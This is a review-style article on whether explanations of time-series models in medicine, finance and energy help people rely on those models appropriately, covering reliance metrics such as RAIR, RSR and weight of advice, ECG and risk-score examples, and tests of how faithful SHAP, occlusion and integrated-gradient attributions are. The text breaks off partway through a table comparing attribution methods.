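# Do explanations of time series models improve or erode appropriate trust? Evidence from medicine, finance and energy

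## What the question is and how reliance is measured

A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same thing over time, such as the voltage between electrodes on a patient's skin, hourly blood pressure, the daily price of a share, or a city's electricity load. Some machine-learning models classify time series, for example by labelling a stretch of signal "heart attack" or "no heart attack". Others forecast values such as the next hour's load or next week's price. Developers often attach an explanation to each output, hoping that people who can see what the output is based on will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have to test whether this happens, because asking people if they like the explanation does not show whether it does.

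*ECGxplain™* (2025), Powerful Medical's description of the explanation feature in its PMcardio app, presents a case involving an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from twelve viewpoints called leads. The textbook sign of a blocked coronary artery is a raised ST segment, the short stretch of trace after each main spike. In this ECG the segment is slightly raised but below the standard threshold, and the T waves that follow it are unusually large in some leads. The app still flagged the trace as a heart attack that needs emergency treatment. It tints the background of the trace blue, darker behind the segments that weighed more in the model's output. Beside each lead it prints a score, which the software calculates by removing that lead and measuring how much the output changes. An emergency physician must decide whether to agree with the model's diagnosis,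 using both their own reading of the ECG and the highlighted signal.

*AI dramatically improves the detection of severe heart attacks*, in Cardiovascular Business, describes a study in which researchers ran PMcardio's heart-attack model on the ECGs of more than 1,000 patients whose symptoms had set off an emergency protocol. The model caught 92 percent of the confirmed heart attacks and correctly cleared 81 percent of the patients who weren't having one, against 71 and 29 percent for standard triage. Always agreeing with the model would therefore be defensible, but since 58.2 percent of these patients did have a heart attack, it would mean about 47 misses and 79 false alarms per 1,000 patients. A useful explanation would help the physician find some of those 126 errors without rejecting the correct calls.

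The blue tint is a heat map, which displays an attribution, a score for how much each input (a channel, a moment or both) contributed to one output. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists six families of explanation method for ECG models alone, most of which produce such scores. A load forecast might instead come with a ranked list of inputs, with yesterday's load above tomorrow's temperature. The ranking often uses SHAP values, which divide the output among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which they can be added. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output, such as the same ECG with a flatter ST segment, which the model would have classified as normal. Some systems retrieve similar past cases and show how they turned out. Others explain the output in a sentence or a paragraph.

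Any of these explanations can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. *WaSP-ECG* gives an example of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful, using the kind of trace described above. One heat map appeared to show a model using the ST segment to detect a heart muscle short of blood, but the model's developers later discovered that it was not doing this.

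### Trust and reliance

Powerful Medical presents its heat map as a step towards trust between clinicians and AI. Trust is easily confused with the clinician's behaviour, which is what matters to the patient. The standard distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and reliance as a behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead treat trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. On both definitions, a person can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator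 may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite example of a customer who distrusts the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

The distinction matters in practice because trust is much easier to measure. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in health care. Of the 57 that explicitly measured trust, 41 did so mainly by self-report, asking people to rate their own trust or confidence. Such a rating can be appropriate in Lee and See's sense if it matches what the system can do. They call this match calibration, and they use overtrust for trust that exceeds the system's capability and distrust for trust that falls short of it. But a rating averaged over a whole session cannot show whether the physician would have caught the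 false alarm on the ninth ECG.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with the model when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each that predates current models. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

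Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself, is one route to over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error that result from it: commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission errors are hard to address with explanations. If a product draws heat maps only for positive findings, for example, the physician has no heat map to inspect when the model misses something.

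### The eight patterns

Researchers can tell whether someone relied on a model only if they know what that person would have answered without it. Most experiments therefore ask participants for a first answer, show them the model's answer (with or without an explanation), and then ask for a final answer. If each of these three answers can be right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns.

| First human answer | Model's answer | Final answer | What happened | Enters |
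|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | a shared error stands | neither rate |
| wrong | wrong | right | the person finds the right answer against both | neither rate |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | RAIR, as a failure |
| wrong | right | right | the model corrects the person | RAIR, as a success |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | RSR, as a failure |
| right | wrong | right | the person catches the model's error | RSR, as a success |
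| right | right | wrong | the person abandons a shared right answer | neither rate |
| right | right | right | agreement, correctly | neither rate |

The two rates in the last column come from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks only at the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the model's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) looks only at the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept the right answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of the model's advice would score 1 on each. In symbols, with N for the number of cases showing a pattern:

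RAIR = N(wrong, right, right) / [N(wrong, right, right) + N(wrong, right, wrong)]

RSR = N(right, wrong, right) / [N(right, wrong, right) + N(right, wrong, wrong)]

Half the table is dropped because, when the person and the model start with the same answer and the person keeps it, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. An older scoring method ignores the first answer and is based only on whether the final one followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. It therefore counts the top row as over-reliance, although the person would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues object that causing a competent person to abandon the right answer is ethically different from failing to correct someone who was already wrong.

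Researchers have not agreed on how to score reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten used the older scoring, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two used a scheme that names each of the eight patterns. That scheme appears in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), a study of ECG readers and radiologists. It calls the fourth row "beneficial over-reliance" because the person went against their own judgement, whereas over-reliance here always means following a wrong model. Two of its four ratios, relative beneficial over-trust and relative beneficial distrust, have the same formulas as RAIR and RSR, so readers can compare results across the two schemes.

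### A worked example

Suppose a person judges 100 cases with a model's help. In 60, the person's first answer and the model's answer are both right, and the person keeps it. In 30 only the model is right, and in the other 10 only the person is. Without an explanation, the person switches to the model's answer in half of the cases where only the model is right (RAIR 0.5) and keeps their own answer in 80% of the cases where only they are right (RSR 0.8). With an explanation, the person finds the model more convincing whether it is right or wrong, so RAIR rises to 0.8 and RSR falls to 0.4.

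| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cases person wrong, model right; 10 the reverse | 60 + 15 + 8 = 83 right | 60 + 24 + 4 = 88 right |
| 10 cases person wrong, model right; 30 the reverse | 60 + 5 + 24 = 89 right | 60 + 8 + 12 = 80 right |

In the top row, the person catches four of the model's ten errors with the explanation, down from eight without it. The explanation still looks like a success on two other measures, because accuracy rises by five points and agreement with the model rises from 77 final answers in 100 to 90.

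The bottom row swaps the 30 and the 10, as might happen if the model degrades because a hospital changes its monitors or a market enters a period unlike the training data. People behave exactly as before, but the explanation now leads to nine fewer right answers. In general, if *a* is the number of cases where only the model is right and *b* the number where only the person is right, the explanation changes the total by 0.3*a* − 0.4*b*. It therefore helps only when *a* is more than a third larger than *b*, so the same explanation can help or hurt depending on the mix of cases. Average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer of the model's errors, and the harm shows up in the average only when those errors become common.

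In the top row, the model alone would have been right in 90 cases, so the person with the explanation (88) still does worse than someone who accepts every output. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term appropriate reliance for performance that beats both the person alone and the model alone, and neither column meets that standard. The case-by-case definition is more useful for safety, because a team can miss the performance target through too little switching or too little resistance, and a designer would fix these two problems differently.

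Real experiments show milder versions of these shifts. Schemmer and colleagues asked online workers to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with a model's advice, and about half of the 199 people they analysed also saw the influential words highlighted. RAIR was 29.6 percent without highlighting and 38.9 percent with it. RSR was 71.9 percent without it and 69.5 percent with it, a difference well within chance. The highlighting seems to have helped, since people took more of the good advice without clearly taking more of the bad. Average trust, on a seven-point questionnaire, was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a study that measured only trust would have reported no effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but not because participants caught more errors. They overrode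 wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a drop that is also compatible with chance.

RSR rests on few cases when the model is good. In the example it rests on ten cases in a hundred, which is not many for telling an RSR of 0.8 from one of 0.4. Experimenters therefore choose cases so that the model errs more often than it would in use. The hotel-review model was 86 percent accurate, but it was wrong on eight of the 16 reviews participants saw. This makes the two rates easier to estimate, but it also makes the average accuracy harder to apply to practice, where the mix of correct and incorrect predictions will differ. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and nine reported RSR.

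### When the answer is a number

Forecasters rarely give answers that are simply right or wrong. For numerical decisions, researchers ask how far the person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 1 that they adopted it, and 0.5 that they moved halfway towards it. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to date historical events and then showed them another student's estimate. The sample question asks for the year the Suez Canal opened, with a first guess of 1905 and advice of 1830. A student who settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years between the first guess and the advice, a weight of about 0.27. This was also the average weight in the study, so students gave their own opinion far more weight than the adviser's.

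*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to the model's may mean that the person followed the model or that they had agreed with it from the start. As in the table, the first estimate is necessary here to distinguish the two.

Weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced someone, but it can't by itself show whether that influence was appropriate. The canal opened in 1869, so the ideal weight in Yaniv's example was 0.48. With better advice, the ideal weight would have been 1, and with advice further from the truth than the first guess, it might have been close to 0. A numerical counterpart to RAIR and RSR would compare the weight people give the model's advice when the model is nearer the truth than they are with the weight they give it when the model is further away.

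The ratio also has no value when the advice equals the first estimate, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it is unstable when the two are close. For example, a grid operator who first expects a load of 1,000 megawatts, sees a forecast of 1,001 and settles on 1,010 has a weight of 10. Someone who moves away from the advice has a negative weight. Researchers often clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues note that this can distort the average and mask how strongly the advice influenced the final estimates.

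### What is particular to time series

Much of the research on reliance uses material that a layperson can check, such as a short text, but a long signal with many channels is harder to check. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) describes time series as typically harder for people to understand than images or text. Strong and colleagues mention a system that compresses about an hour of a newborn's brain recording into some five seconds of sound because reading the whole trace takes so long. When people cannot check a signal at a glance, they cannot easily check a heat map laid over it.

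Decisions also repeat as data arrive. A nurse who silences an alarm at two o'clock will see another at three, by which time a sensor may have slipped and made the model less reliable. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for trust that follows such changes in what a system can do, but Raees and Papangelis found that most studies score each interaction separately and leave largely unexplored how reliance develops over time. People also often learn late, or never, whether a prediction was right. A load forecast can be checked the next day, but a warning that a patient will deteriorate may prompt treatment that prevents the deterioration. Nobody can then tell whether the warning was right, so neither RAIR nor RSR can be computed for that case.

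## Arguments for and against explanations as a safeguard

Someone who sees only "heart attack" or "high risk" on a screen can accept it, ignore it or redo the whole task. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a trial in which a good model seems to have made little difference for this reason. Software at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre analysed calls as they came in and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it had found more arrests than dispatchers did, and sooner. In the randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without them. The alerts came with no explanation, so dispatchers could not tell right alerts from wrong ones. Hildt suspects that this contributed, but notes that no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons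 and that frequent false alerts may also have put them off.

The argument for explanations is that they let a person judge a model's output without redoing the task. The explanation shows what the output depended on, and the person rejects the output if it should have depended on something else. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan while its heat map highlights an artefact outside the lung. The equivalent on an ECG would be a heat map that highlights a stretch where an electrode had come loose.

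Explanations work as a safeguard only under four conditions. The explanation has to be faithful, or the person is judging a reason the model never used, as with the heat map in *WaSP-ECG*. Bad outputs have to come with visibly bad reasons. The person has to be able to recognize a good reason. And checking the output has to take less effort than doing the task unaided.

Fok and Weld doubt that bad outputs usually come with bad reasons. A model can be wrong for a credible reason. Inflammation of the sac around the heart can raise the ST segment, as a heart attack can, so a heat map over that segment can look right even when the model has wrongly diagnosed a heart attack. If a model is right but gives a bad reason, the person using it may reject a correct answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the case from scratch.

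*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows formally why the person's own knowledge matters. Most explanations derive from the model alone, so they can teach people how it behaves, but people can't work out where it is wrong unless they already know something about how cases relate to the correct answers. In a yes-or-no task, someone who knows the model's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. In the paper's experiments, participants agreed with the model more often when they had no intuitions about the task. They also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions, which helps only if those intuitions are sound.

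How far clinicians can use an explanation to check a model's prediction depends on the task. When a model flags a possible heart attack and highlights the ST segment in two ECG leads, a cardiologist can measure how far the segment rises above the baseline and knows what a given height means. Another model might use vital signs and blood tests to estimate a ward patient's risk of deterioration within 48 hours at 30 percent, listing fast breathing and falling blood pressure as the main contributors. A nurse can count the patient's breaths, but nobody at the bedside can confirm that the risk is 30 percent.

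### Can an explanation vouch for one prediction?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object to using explanations for individual patients. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for a single case, because users often can't tell whether a given explanation is sensible and fall back on an unwarranted intuition. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead. An auditor who looks through a thousand heat maps may notice that many are darkest over the same noisy electrode, a pattern that a physician can't see in one patient's heat map.

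Babic and colleagues (2021) add in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that an explanation can make people falsely believe they understand the model. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term for this, "ersatz understanding". If they are right, explanations could make things worse, because a physician who feels the output makes sense has less reason to look for an error.

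Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so when a heat map highlights a kidney, the reader can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in that region. But each value in a health record has a meaning, so if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose, a clinician can consider whether glucose should matter here. The clinician may also see that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and distrust the prediction.

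An ECG falls somewhere between the two. One voltage sample means as little as one pixel, but cardiologists have named and measured the parts of the heartbeat. They can assess a marked ST segment, but they can't tell from the mark whether the model responded to the segment's height, its slope or some noise on top of it. The inputs to the risk score are the kind of data Cinà and colleagues have in mind. Here an explanation can sometimes discredit a prediction, but it can hardly ever confirm one. If a dangerously low blood pressure heads the list and the patient is sitting up and chatting, the nurse has probably found a faulty cuff, and with it a bad prediction. But when every item on the list is true and plausible, the nurse still doesn't know whether 30 percent is right.

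### Models that need no separate explanation

In her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or point scores. Reading the model itself avoids relying on an explanation produced afterwards, which approximates the model and may differ from it. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, also say that developers should prefer a simple readable model whenever possible. They cite a stroke prediction model, co-developed by Rudin, that matched the accuracy of the best-performing machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as a conventional clinical score.

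That model predicts from a patient's record, and a readable model is harder to build from raw signals. Babic and colleagues observe that developers tend to choose opaque models for very high-dimensional data because they expect better performance. To build a readable ECG model, someone has to decide in advance which measurements count. A rule based only on the standard ST threshold would be easy to check, but it would have missed the heart attack that PMcardio flagged. For the 48-hour risk, hospitals already use scores that nurses can add up by hand, but nurses still can't check the forecast itself.

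So a readable model guarantees faithfulness but does not change the other three conditions. This may be why, according to Fok and Weld, earlier experiments found no significant difference between the decisions people made with readable models and those they made with opaque models that had explanations added.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, discusses another alternative, reliabilism, which justifies using an opaque model by evidence that it performs reliably. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that testing a model doesn't rule out explaining it, and that a model may become less reliable when its input data change. Still, for an output like the 48-hour risk, the model's track record in similar patients is probably the best evidence a clinician can get.

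### Explanations as proofs of the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful for a single decision if it helps the person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning. Their example is a maze. Finding a way through a large maze is slow, but checking a drawn path is quick, even if the model did not use that path to reach its answer. However, a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one.

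Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments, recording whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer and whether people with the model did better than either alone. The combination outperformed both in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification. It did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it also did so when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. Stock price prediction and sepsis treatment, the tasks closest to time series, are among the 21. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged verifiability themselves, after the results had been published. A better test would classify the tasks before running the experiments.

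The marked ST segment allows only partial verification, because measuring it shows whether the segment is raised but not whether an artery is blocked. A long recording is more like the maze. If a model reports a dangerous rhythm in a 24-hour ECG and marks the ten seconds where it occurred, a cardiologist can confirm it almost at once. But if the model reports that the recording is clear, it has nothing to mark, and the cardiologist has to go through all 24 hours to check.

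Clinicians cannot verify the risk score, which is also a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose two patients have identical readings and scores, but only one deteriorates. The usual definition judges each case by its outcome, so acting on the score was appropriate for one patient and inappropriate for the other, although no clinician could have told them apart. Fok and Weld therefore propose "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when people follow the model in cases where it is expected to do better than they would. This suits forecasts, but it requires researchers to estimate how accurate the person and the model each are on that type of case.

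### What an explanation could add for a perfect reasoner

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, approach the question through decision theory. Let *x* be the case, such as an ECG, *ŷ* the model's output and *z* the explanation, which the software computes from *x* and *ŷ*. Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of trace, output and explanation goes with each true diagnosis, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If R(V) is this reasoner's average payoff after seeing information V, then

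R(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = R(*x*, *ŷ*)

The explanation can't lower the payoff, because the reasoner is free to ignore it. It can't raise the payoff either, because the input *x* and the model's output *ŷ* already determine the explanation *z*, so the probability of a heart attack is the same with or without it. By the same logic, the model's output is redundant for an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's input.

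No physician reasons like this, so explanations could still help, but the result shows that any benefit has to come from making up for human limits. Guo and colleagues describe two such limits. Some people perceive the signal imprecisely and may find the explanation easier to use than the raw trace. Others form the right belief but choose the wrong action. The proof also assumes that the person has the model's inputs. A nurse who gets the risk score on a phone, without the readings behind it, could learn something new from a list of the factors that contributed to it.

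They therefore disagree with Fok and Weld. An explanation that doesn't verify the answer might still help, for example by showing people that the model is unreliable on this kind of case, so that they rely more on their own knowledge. Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews seems to support them. Highlighting influential words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), although highlighted words can't prove that a review is fake. But highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting carries no information about the review or the model, so much of the gain may have come from people accepting more advice from a model that was far more accurate than they were.

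### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the model against what they gain by being right, and accept the model's answer when checking isn't worth the effort. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking substantially easier. The paper suggests that many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

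They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated model suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people scored alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the path to it, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants gave no answer before seeing the suggestion, so over-reliance is measured the older way, as the share of wrong suggestions they accepted.

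The first experiment compared highlighting to no explanation on mazes of three sizes, and the later ones varied the form of the explanation and participants' pay. The table gives the differences as coefficients from a statistical model, not as percentage points. A positive coefficient means more over-reliance in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
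| No explanation vs highlighted path | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per correct maze | 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

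Highlighting the path clearly reduced over-reliance only on the largest mazes, which were hardest to solve unaided. Written directions gave the same path but were tedious to follow, and they did no better than no explanation at any maze size. In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. In the last experiment, participants were also willing to give up credits for easier checking. They chose between working without an explanation for 100 credits and working with one for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

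These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters when the other three conditions are met, as they were here by design. The path led to the exit the model suggested, every wrong suggestion came with a visible error, and everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall. A heat map on a signal doesn't guarantee any of these conditions, and no real interface can mark the model's errors in blue, because that would require already having the right answer.

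The account can also be adjusted afterward to explain results that don't seem to fit it. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried a question-answering task with one or five paragraphs of text, saw no large effect and stopped early. They concluded that five paragraphs had been too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed for the answer. That may be correct, but a theory about effort is testable only if researchers measure effort before they see the results.

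Marking the ST segment on a standard ten-second ECG probably saves a cardiologist little time, because finding the segment is not the hard part. A similar mark on the 24-hour recording could save hours. The list beside the risk score saves the nurse almost no effort, because the nurse has no way to check the forecast. Every check is harder under time pressure. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead.

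The account implies that people will check less as models improve, unless checking becomes easier at the same rate, and that they will miss the rare errors that remain. If a model is wrong on one maze in five and a check always finds the right exit, checking earns an extra ten cents per maze at the 50-cent rate. If the model is wrong on one maze in a hundred, checking earns an extra half a cent. Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, for example by making people record their own answer first.

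### Where the predictions differ

These positions imply different results for RAIR (taking good advice) and RSR (resisting bad advice).

| Position | Marked ST segment | 48-hour risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the reason exposes errors | RSR rises | RSR rises when the listed reasons look wrong |
| False hope (Ghassemi and colleagues, Babic and colleagues) | RSR stays flat or falls, even if RAIR rises | Same |
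| Verification (Fok and Weld) | RSR rises as far as measuring the segment settles the diagnosis | No gain from any kind of explanation |
| Making up for human limits (Guo and colleagues) | Readers who would have overlooked the segment gain, experts don't | Gains are possible if staff underuse the patient's data |
| Cost of checking (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Small gain on a short trace, larger on a long one | No gain unless the list makes some useful check cheaper |

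If Rudin is right, people should catch more errors with a readable model than with an equally accurate opaque model that has explanations added.

An experiment can only decide between these arguments if it includes enough wrong outputs to estimate RSR, some of them with plausible explanations. Including both novices and experts would test whether the benefit depends on what people miss by themselves. Showing one group a meaningless explanation, like the random highlighting on the hotel reviews, would show how much of any effect comes from the information in the explanation rather than its mere presence.

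## Computational tests: what attributions on time series show and miss

Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model without recruiting users. They can alter the stretch of signal that an attribution marks as important and see whether the output changes, or retrain the model and see whether the new attribution marks the same stretch. Such tests can expose an attribution that misdescribes the model, but they can't show whether a physician would catch more errors with the explanation.

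### Three ways to score the inputs

Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on a series *x*, for instance the probability of a heart attack given an ECG. The simplest method, occlusion, replaces one part *p* of the series with a neutral value and measures how far the output falls:

score(*p*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *p* replaced)

PMcardio's lead scores follow the idea of occlusion, which is to remove an input and measure how much the output changes. This goes wrong when inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two neighbouring leads shows a raised ST segment and 0 otherwise, and in a given ECG both do. Removing one lead leaves the output at 1 because the other still shows a raised ST segment. Each lead therefore scores 0, even though the output depends only on these two leads.

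Gradient methods use the slope ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, which measures how much the output changes when input *i* changes slightly. At the actual series this slope can be almost flat even for an important input, because a model that is already certain barely responds to small changes. Integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline series *x*′, moving in a straight line to the real one and averaging the slope along the way:

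IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real series. The scores of all the inputs add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

SHAP values apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. With *d* inputs, input *i* gets

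SHAPᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the output once *S* is known. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. In the two-lead example, whichever lead comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so averaging over both orders gives each lead 0.5.

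The number of sets doubles with every extra input. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second has 60,000 inputs. Software therefore has to estimate the values from a sample of the sets, or treat each window of signal as a single input.

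### Choices that change the picture

All three methods compare the real series with one in which something is missing, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice matters with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input nothing and the second everything. The model and its output are the same in both cases, and each attribution is correct for its baseline.

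Time series have no obvious neutral value. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reports that earlier evaluations tried zero, the mean and the inverted series as replacements, for lack of a better option. On an ECG, zero is a flat trace, which is roughly what a normal ST segment looks like. A blood pressure of zero would mean that the heart had stopped or the cuff was detached. Replacing a day of electricity load with its mean removes the daily cycle, and replacing it with random noise produces readings like those from a faulty meter. If the developers have standardised the data, zero and the mean are the same.

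The unit being altered also matters. Altering a single ECG sample usually changes very little, since the samples on either side nearly determine it. Altering a window can remove a whole wave, and altering a lead removes one view of every wave.

The sum of individual scores can also differ from the score for the whole group. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, found this problem in a neural network that forecasts grocery sales. For an item that was almost always on promotion, the summed SHAP scores for promotion could come out near zero, wrongly suggesting that the model ignored promotions. Kechyn instead starts from an input with every value set to the baseline, reveals one group of inputs at a time and records how the forecast changes. These steps add up exactly to the forecast, but they depend on the order in which the groups appear. In the multiplication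 example with a baseline of (0, 0), whichever input comes second would get all the credit.

### Two correlated readings

When data are correlated, the software can draw the missing values either independently of the remaining readings or conditionally on them.

Suppose two successive readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The model outputs the second reading, so *f* = *x*₂. Both readings are 2.

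If only the first reading is known, independent replacement draws the second from its overall distribution, and the average output is 0. Conditional replacement draws it from the values that usually follow a first reading of 2, which average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

| Known readings | Average output, independent replacement | Average output, conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0 | 1.8 |
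| second only | 2 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

SHAP averages what each reading adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

| | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 | (1.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.9 |
| Second reading | (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 | (2 + 0.2) / 2 = 1.1 |

Conditional SHAP gives nearly half the credit to a reading the model never uses, because that reading helps predict the one it does use. Independent replacement correctly gives the unused reading no credit, but it tests combinations that hardly ever occur. When the first reading is 2, half of the second readings it draws are 0 or lower, whereas in real data a second reading that low would follow a 2 about once in 55,000 times. These pairs do no harm when the model is this simple, but a neural network has been trained on almost none of them, so its output on them could be anything.

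Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey consider independent replacement suited to debugging a model and conditional replacement suited to finding out which readings are informative in real data. For deciding whether to overrule an output, the independent version is often more useful. If a nurse suspects that the sensor had slipped when it took the first reading, the useful answer is 0, because correcting that reading wouldn't change the output. With a ranked list that gives the first reading 0.9, the nurse would check the wrong thing.

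### Direct and mediated influence

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), posted in July, generalizes this problem. It argues that common attribution methods confuse direct influence on a forecast with mediated influence. In an autocorrelated series, where each reading resembles the ones before it, an early reading has direct influence if the model uses it, and mediated influence if it only predicts a later reading that the model uses.

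Its central proof concerns a score based on how far the average output shifts once a single reading is known. In the example above, learning that the first reading is 2 shifts the average output from 0 to 1.8. A different model, *f* = *x*₂ − 1.8*x*₁, gives the first reading the larger weight, and learning the same reading shifts its average output from 0 to −1.8. The two shifts are the same size, so a model that ignores the first reading gets the same score as one that relies on it heavily.

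Another construction makes the second reading an exact multiple of the first, *x*₂ = δ*x*₁, and adds the term γ(*x*₂ − δ*x*₁) to the model. This term is zero for every series that can occur, so the model's outputs stay the same, but its gradient changes because the formula now contains *x*₁. The paper tested a range of methods on three small models and measured how much attribution each method assigned to the first reading.

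| Method | Model ignores the first reading | Model uses the first reading | Model has the extra term that is always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by the paper's criterion | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
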